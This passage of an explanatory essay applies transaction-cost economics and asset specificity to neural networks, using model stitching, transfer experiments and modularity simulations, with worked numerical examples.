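3. People have limited foresight, so their contract can't cover everything that might happen.
4. When a large disturbance makes the contract a poor fit, they have to renegotiate, and each can exploit the other's dependence.
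5. Common ownership avoids the bargaining because one management can change both sides together.

Merging also makes managers work less hard, because they no longer keep the profits of their own stage. Williamson therefore predicts that companies will buy from each other when assets are generic and merge when assets are specific.

Suppose a supplier buys a press for 100 to make panels for a car maker. The panels are worth 150 to the car maker, which agrees to pay 120. Once the press is in place, the car maker demands a lower price, and they settle halfway between 120 and the press's resale value. A merger would avoid the renegotiation but weaken incentives, at a cost of 10.

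| | Generic press | Specific press |
|---|---|---|
| Resale value | 95 | 30 |
| Price after renegotiation | 107.5 | 75 |
| Supplier's profit | 7.5 | −25 |
| Joint gain if the companies stay separate | 50 | 0, because the supplier won't invest |
| Joint gain if they merge | 40 | 40 |

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) made a closely related argument in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*. They focus on the appropriable quasi-rent, the value an asset would lose by moving to its next best user. Here it is 25 for the generic press and 90 for the specific one. They assume that as this amount grows, the cost of contracting rises faster than the cost of merging.

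The best-known example is Fisher Body, which made car bodies for General Motors under a contract from 1919. Demand rose sharply in 1925, Fisher refused to build a plant near a General Motors factory in Flint, Michigan, and General Motors decided to take the company over in 1926. Economists dispute both this history and the general conclusion. *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership* (Klein, 1988) returns to the case in light of Ronald Coase's objection that a long-term contract may work as well as a merger. But Williamson cites more than 800 tests of the theory by 2006, with broadly favourable results.

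Melissa Schilling, a management scholar, extended the idea to systems in general in 2000. She used the term "synergistic specificity" for the degree to which a system works better because its components are specific to one another. A system with high synergistic specificity can do things that a modular system can't, but its components are harder to recombine. Schilling argues that such specificity pushes systems towards integration, while variety in the available components and in what people want from the system pushes them towards modularity. Personal computers, for example, started as all-in-one packages and became assemblies of interchangeable parts.

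### Specificity in a network

The studies of co-adapted units and genes described so far don't test Williamson's theory, so applying it to networks is an analysis rather than an established result. An asset's resale value corresponds to how well part of a network works with a different partner. The part's specificity can then be defined as the performance lost when an equivalent part from another network replaces its partner.

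In the two-weight example used to explain dropout, both inputs are 1 and the output should be 1. The weights (10, −9) and (½, ½) both give the right answer. Replacing the −9 with a ½ from the second solution raises the output to 10.5 and the squared error from 0 to 90.25. Replacing one of the ½ weights with the 0 from another solution, (1, 0), gives an error of only 0.25. In this example, the error after a swap is always the square of the difference between the old weight and the new one.

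Specificity in this sense differs from dependence. Swapping the second weights of the solutions (10, −9) and (10.1, −9.1) produces an error of 0.01 in each, but removing either weight from either solution produces an error of at least 81. These weights are strongly co-adapted but barely specific, like nuts and bolts that all have the same thread. Ablation and dropout reveal dependence because they remove parts, but revealing specificity requires replacing a part with its counterpart from another solution.

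A replacement can also fail merely because its signals are scaled differently. As with the rescaled ReLU units described earlier, two networks can compute the same function with signals of different sizes. Connecting half of one to half of the other might make the output ten times too large, but multiplying by a constant fixes it. A fair test of specificity should allow for simple conversions like this one.

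### Retraining half a network

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, measured how hard it is to train new layers to work with layers kept from a trained network. They randomly split ImageNet's 1,000 categories into two halves and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then froze the first few layers of a trained network, gave the remaining layers new random weights, and trained those on the same 500 categories as before.

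The original networks classified 62.5% of new images correctly. Retrained networks matched this when only the first one or two layers were frozen. Accuracy was lower with three to six frozen layers, and lowest with four or five. The drop in accuracy disappeared when the early layers could keep learning.

The frozen layers had worked well with the original later layers, so good weights for them existed, but training the later layers again failed to find those weights. Yosinski and colleagues conclude that neighbouring layers contained "fragile co-adapted features", which gradient descent could find only by training the layers together.

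Performance was close to normal with six or seven frozen layers. Yosinski and colleagues suggest that one or two layers are easy to relearn, or that the last layers are less co-adapted. Dropout might also have contributed, since this design used it in layers 6 and 7 but not in the first five. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

Yosinski and colleagues also transferred frozen layers to a network trained on the other 500 categories. Most of the drop in accuracy came from broken co-adaptation when three to five layers were transferred, and from features that suited the old categories better than the new ones when six or seven were. With seven layers transferred, accuracy fell 8% if the categories had been split at random, but 25% if one network had learned man-made objects and the other natural ones. Similarly, an asset's resale value depends on how closely its next best use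 resembles its present one.

Much of this specificity disappeared when the transferred layers could also learn the new categories. The networks then did 1.6% better on average than networks trained from scratch.

### Joining two trained networks

Instead of growing a new partner, researchers can take one from another trained network. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced this method, called stitching, in 2015. If *f* and *g* are two trained networks, the stitched network computes

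*g*_late(*T*(*f*_early(*x*)))

where *f*_early is the first part of *f*, *g*_late is the last part of *g*, and *T* is a small converting layer. Both parts stay frozen, and only *T* learns. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021), by Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, defines the stitching penalty as the error of the stitched network minus the error of *g*. This is close to the definition of specificity above, with an allowance for conversion. The converting layer is deliberately simple, so that it translates signals rather than doing new work.

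The penalties are often small. *Neural Organ Transplantation (NOT)* (2026) summarises the 2021 results as a loss of only 2–5% in accuracy, even between networks trained by very different methods, with middle layers stitching best. In the experiments of Yosinski and colleagues, however, retraining had failed worst at the middle layers. These results are compatible, because stitching supplies a later half that is already trained. Middle layers may need a partner that is hard to retrain but can be taken from another network, since separate networks often learn similar things. By the definition above, they would be strongly co-adapted but not very specific.

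But the penalty may be small because the converting layer compensates for the mismatch. In the two-weight example, a converter can multiply the signal from the transplanted ½ by −18, which gives −9 and restores the correct output. The weights ½ and −9 still aren't interchangeable, because the converter has rebuilt the missing weight.

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found signs of this problem in small image networks. Accuracy could be high even when the converter connected a late layer of one network to a much earlier layer of the other, though one would expect the signals at those layers to be quite different. They suspect that converters find signals that lead to similar answers, rather than reproducing the ones the receiving layers normally get. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021), by Csiszárik and colleagues, reports a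 more extreme case. The highest layers of a network with random weights could use the features of a network trained on ImageNet, with only a 3% relative drop in accuracy. Random layers aren't adapted to any partner, so good performance after stitching doesn't show that two parts were adapted to each other beforehand.

The result also depends on the converter's design, position and training. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) notes that design and position affect how similar two networks seem. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) joined two large vision models, SigLIP and DINOv2. A converter trained to match DINOv2's activity at the joint left a fairly large difference in the final features. Training it to match the final features instead left a much smaller difference.

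Co-adaptation is one possible reason. Suppose the receiving part computes 10*a* − 9*b*. If the converter's errors in *a* and *b* are 0.1 and −0.1, the output is wrong by 1.9. If they are 0.09 and 0.1, the output is exactly right, even though the converted signals are almost as far off. When parts are co-adapted, the size of the converter's errors matters less than whether they cancel.

Some researchers now use stitching to build new systems. *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data* (2025) stitches models trained on separate datasets, and *KLAS* (2026) uses similarity to decide where to join networks for a better balance of accuracy and efficiency. *NinaXander* (2026) attempts to connect frozen language models with different architectures through a shared internal format.

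### One whole or several modules

If co-adapted parts are like specific assets, they might make a network more integrated. Each new connection between two modules lets their weights adjust further to each other, which makes the modules harder to separate.

For example, suppose a module has to output a quantity whose average square is 1, and its only input is a reading of that quantity with added noise of variance 0.1. With a weight of 1 on that reading, its average squared error is 0.1. Another module has a second reading, with independent noise of the same variance. A connection to that module lets the first one average the two readings, giving each a weight of ½, which lowers the error to 0.05. If the connection is then cut, the error rises to 0.275, because the first module still gives its own reading a weight of only ½.

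Adding the connection lowered the loss by 0.05, but removing it raises the loss by 0.225 until the other weight readjusts. Williamson describes the same change in companies, which can easily end their relationship before they invest in it but not afterwards. This change can keep a search that tries one deletion at a time from finding a better network. Suppose every connection carries a penalty of 0.1. The loss plus penalties would be 0.25 with two connections and 0.2 with one connection of weight 1. But immediately after the deletion, before the remaining weight readjusts, the total is 0.375, so the search rejects the deletion. A penalty that weakens the connection gradually can avoid this problem.

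Specificity could instead mark the boundaries between modules. After two companies merge, the economy can still be modular, with close ties within companies and market exchange between them. Likewise, co-adapted genes can fuse into one inherited unit that still combines with many different partners.

Whether the nodes form separate modules or a single group depends on where the specific links are. Suppose two triangles of nodes are joined by a bridge, and two nodes merge whenever the specificity of their link is above 2. If the links inside the triangles have a specificity of 5 and the bridge has 1, each triangle becomes a module. If the bridge rises to 3, all six nodes merge into one group. A single specific link is enough to merge two modules, so they stay separate only if something keeps every link between them generic.

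Recombination keeps changing the partners of genes on different chromosomes, which makes those genes less likely to become specific to one another. In ordinary training, every unit has the same partners from beginning to end. The noisy readings show that a useful connection between modules can then become specific simply because both sides adjust to it.

### Parts without interests of their own

The argument about the press has no counterpart inside a network, because training adjusts all the units to reduce the same error. There are no separate gains to renegotiate, and no investment is withheld for fear of exploitation. Genes are a partial exception, because variants of the same gene compete with each other, but no bargaining takes place between them either.

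In terms of ownership, a network is like a company that has already merged. This matters for a puzzle Williamson discusses about why the whole economy isn't one firm. Such a firm could leave each division alone except when intervening would help, so it should never do worse than separate companies. Williamson's answer is that nobody can enforce a promise to intervene only when it helps. The owner controls the accounts and can shift profits away from a division, which gives its managers less reason to work hard.

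Selective intervention works in a network, at least on the training data, because a new connection with a weight of zero changes nothing, and training will strengthen it only if that lowers the error. Without a penalty on connections, then, nothing stops the network from becoming a single, densely connected module. This matches the finding that connection penalties can produce modules. Networks lack both the bargaining that favours integration in a company and the weak incentives that limit it.

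The theory also assumes that there is a separable interface between the parts, which networks often lack. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, defines a transaction as the transfer of a good or service across a "technologically separable interface". The press and the car factory are separate stages of production whoever owns them, and the theory explains whether one company should own both. It doesn't explain why the stages are separable, which is the question for networks. Adding a connection to a network can also remove an interface, which a merger doesn't do.

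The difficulty of adapting does carry over to networks. Williamson calls adaptation the central purpose of economic organisation and distinguishes changes that each side can make alone from changes that both have to make together. Experiments by Yosinski and colleagues show this difference in a neural network. Later layers couldn't recover the original accuracy while the early layers were frozen, but no accuracy was lost when both could change.

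Bargaining becomes possible when different organisations own the parts. Suppose one company trains a converter for another company's language model. The converter may be worthless with any other model, or after an update to the same one, so the model's owner could demand a higher price for continued access. This would be ordinary asset specificity, even though the asset is part of a neural network.

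### Why changing goals have the opposite effect

Williamson predicts mergers when specific assets combine with large disturbances that the contract didn't anticipate. If networks followed the same rule, changing goals would make them more integrated. But in Kashtan and Alon's experiments, changing goals made networks more modular, and their circuits became less modular when the goal stayed fixed.

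One possible explanation is that the prediction about mergers treats specificity as fixed, while a network's search can change it. Williamson, citing his 1985 work with Michael Riordan, notes that companies can change it too, by redesigning a product to rely less on specific assets, though the product will then perform less well. Frequent disturbances might make this loss of performance worthwhile.

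A made-up example shows how this could reverse the prediction. Let *s* be how closely two parts fit each other, and let their value, compared with that of generic parts, be

10*s* − *s*²/2 − *kus* − *F*

- The first two terms are the benefit of a close fit, which grows more slowly as *s* increases.
- *u* is the number of disturbances per period.
- *k* is the cost of refitting the parts after a disturbance, per unit of *s*. It is 2 for separate owners, who have to bargain, and 1 for a single owner.
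- *F* is the cost of merging, which is 12 for a single owner and 0 for separate owners.

The table gives this value when *s* is stuck at 10 and when the owners can choose the best *s*.

| Disturbances | *s* = 10, separate | *s* = 10, merged | Best *s*, separate | Best *s*, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 28 | 32 (*s* = 8) | 28.5 (*s* = 9) |
| 3 | −10 | 8 | 8 (*s* = 4) | 12.5 (*s* = 7) |
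| 6 | −70 | −22 | 0 (*s* = 0) | −4 (*s* = 4) |

If *s* is fixed at 10, merging becomes more attractive as disturbances become more common, as Williamson predicts. If the owners can choose *s*, merging is best at three disturbances, but at six the best option is to use generic parts and stay separate. Under the same theory, more uncertainty can therefore favor merging or staying separate, depending on whether the owners can choose *s*.

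A network has no owners to merge, so only *s* can be adjusted, and it can differ from link to link. With *k* = 2, the best *s* is 10 for a link that never has to change and 4 for one that has to change three times per period. In Kashtan and Alon's modular circuits, the connections inside each XOR could stay the same when the goal switched, but some of those in the final gates had to change. We would expect a close fit inside each XOR, then, and a looser one between the XORs and the final gates. If the goals are random and unrelated, all the links may have to change, so no group of parts benefits from fitting closely. A close fit has no drawback anywhere when the goal is fixed.

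This explanation is consistent with the experiments, but it has two gaps. First, *s* measures how closely parts fit, not how many connections there are between them. Two modules could exchange generic signals through many connections, and *Q* would then be low. The explanation therefore also needs the assumption that looser fits usually require fewer connections.

Second, companies can look ahead and avoid a specific investment, but neither evolution nor gradient descent anticipates the next goal. Selection can only remove circuits after they have adapted too slowly to a change of goal. Goals must therefore change often enough for closely fitted parts to cause losses before they spread. Rare changes would be more like Williamson's unforeseen disturbances, which come after the parts have become specific.

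Swapping parts between circuits would test specificity more directly than measuring *Q*. Researchers could evolve many circuits under fixed goals and many under varying goals, then exchange their XOR parts. Signals in these circuits are either 0 or 1, so the only conversion needed would be to reverse some of them. If varying goals reduce specificity, swaps should do less damage in circuits that evolved under varying goals. Some circuits may be too tangled to have a separate XOR part, which would itself be evidence of integration.

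People can also decide in advance how specific the parts of a network should be. *Neural Interoperability Protocols* (2026) is about specifying compatibility between networks before training, as engineers fix the size of a plug. A shared standard could keep links generic even if the goal never changed, though it might bring the loss of performance that Williamson mentions.

### Boundaries in the wrong place

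Dividing a system into the wrong modules can be worse than leaving it whole. *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2004) simulated companies that had to make 30 yes-or-no decisions. The decisions formed five true modules, with many interactions inside each module and a few between them. Designers didn't know the true modules and divided the decisions into anywhere from one module to 30. In each period, the simulation reversed one decision in each of the designers' modules and kept the change if that module's own performance improved.

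After 100 periods, designs with the correct five modules scored 0.680 on average, while designs with a single module scored 0.663. With 30 modules, performance cycled between 0.565 and 0.575. Too little modularity mainly slowed improvement, since the single-module design reached 0.685 by period 1,000. Too much modularity stopped progress almost completely, because changes that improved one module kept harming others. For example, if decision A does well when it matches B, and B does well when it differs from A, then placing them in separate modules can lead to an endless cycle in which each change reverses the other module's gain.

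The results also depended on how the companies searched. In another version, companies stopped changing single decisions and only replaced whole modules with better ones from other companies. Too much modularity then did less harm than too little, because replacing a large module changes many good decisions along with the bad ones. When companies used both methods, too much modularity was again worse, with performance falling by 0.0075 for each module above five and 0.0059 for each module below five.

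Ordinary network training resembles the single-module design in that it evaluates every change by the error of the whole network. It can therefore improve slowly or get stuck, but it doesn't optimize the parts for separate scores. The danger of too much modularity is more relevant when people train parts separately, each with its own objective.

Wrong boundaries may also do less harm in networks than in these companies. Ethiraj and Levinthal fixed the interactions between decisions in advance, so a bad division could never become a good one. A network's interactions form during training and can adapt to the boundaries. Filan and colleagues used random tags to set up groups before training, so the boundaries were unrelated to the task, yet the digit classifiers lost almost no accuracy.
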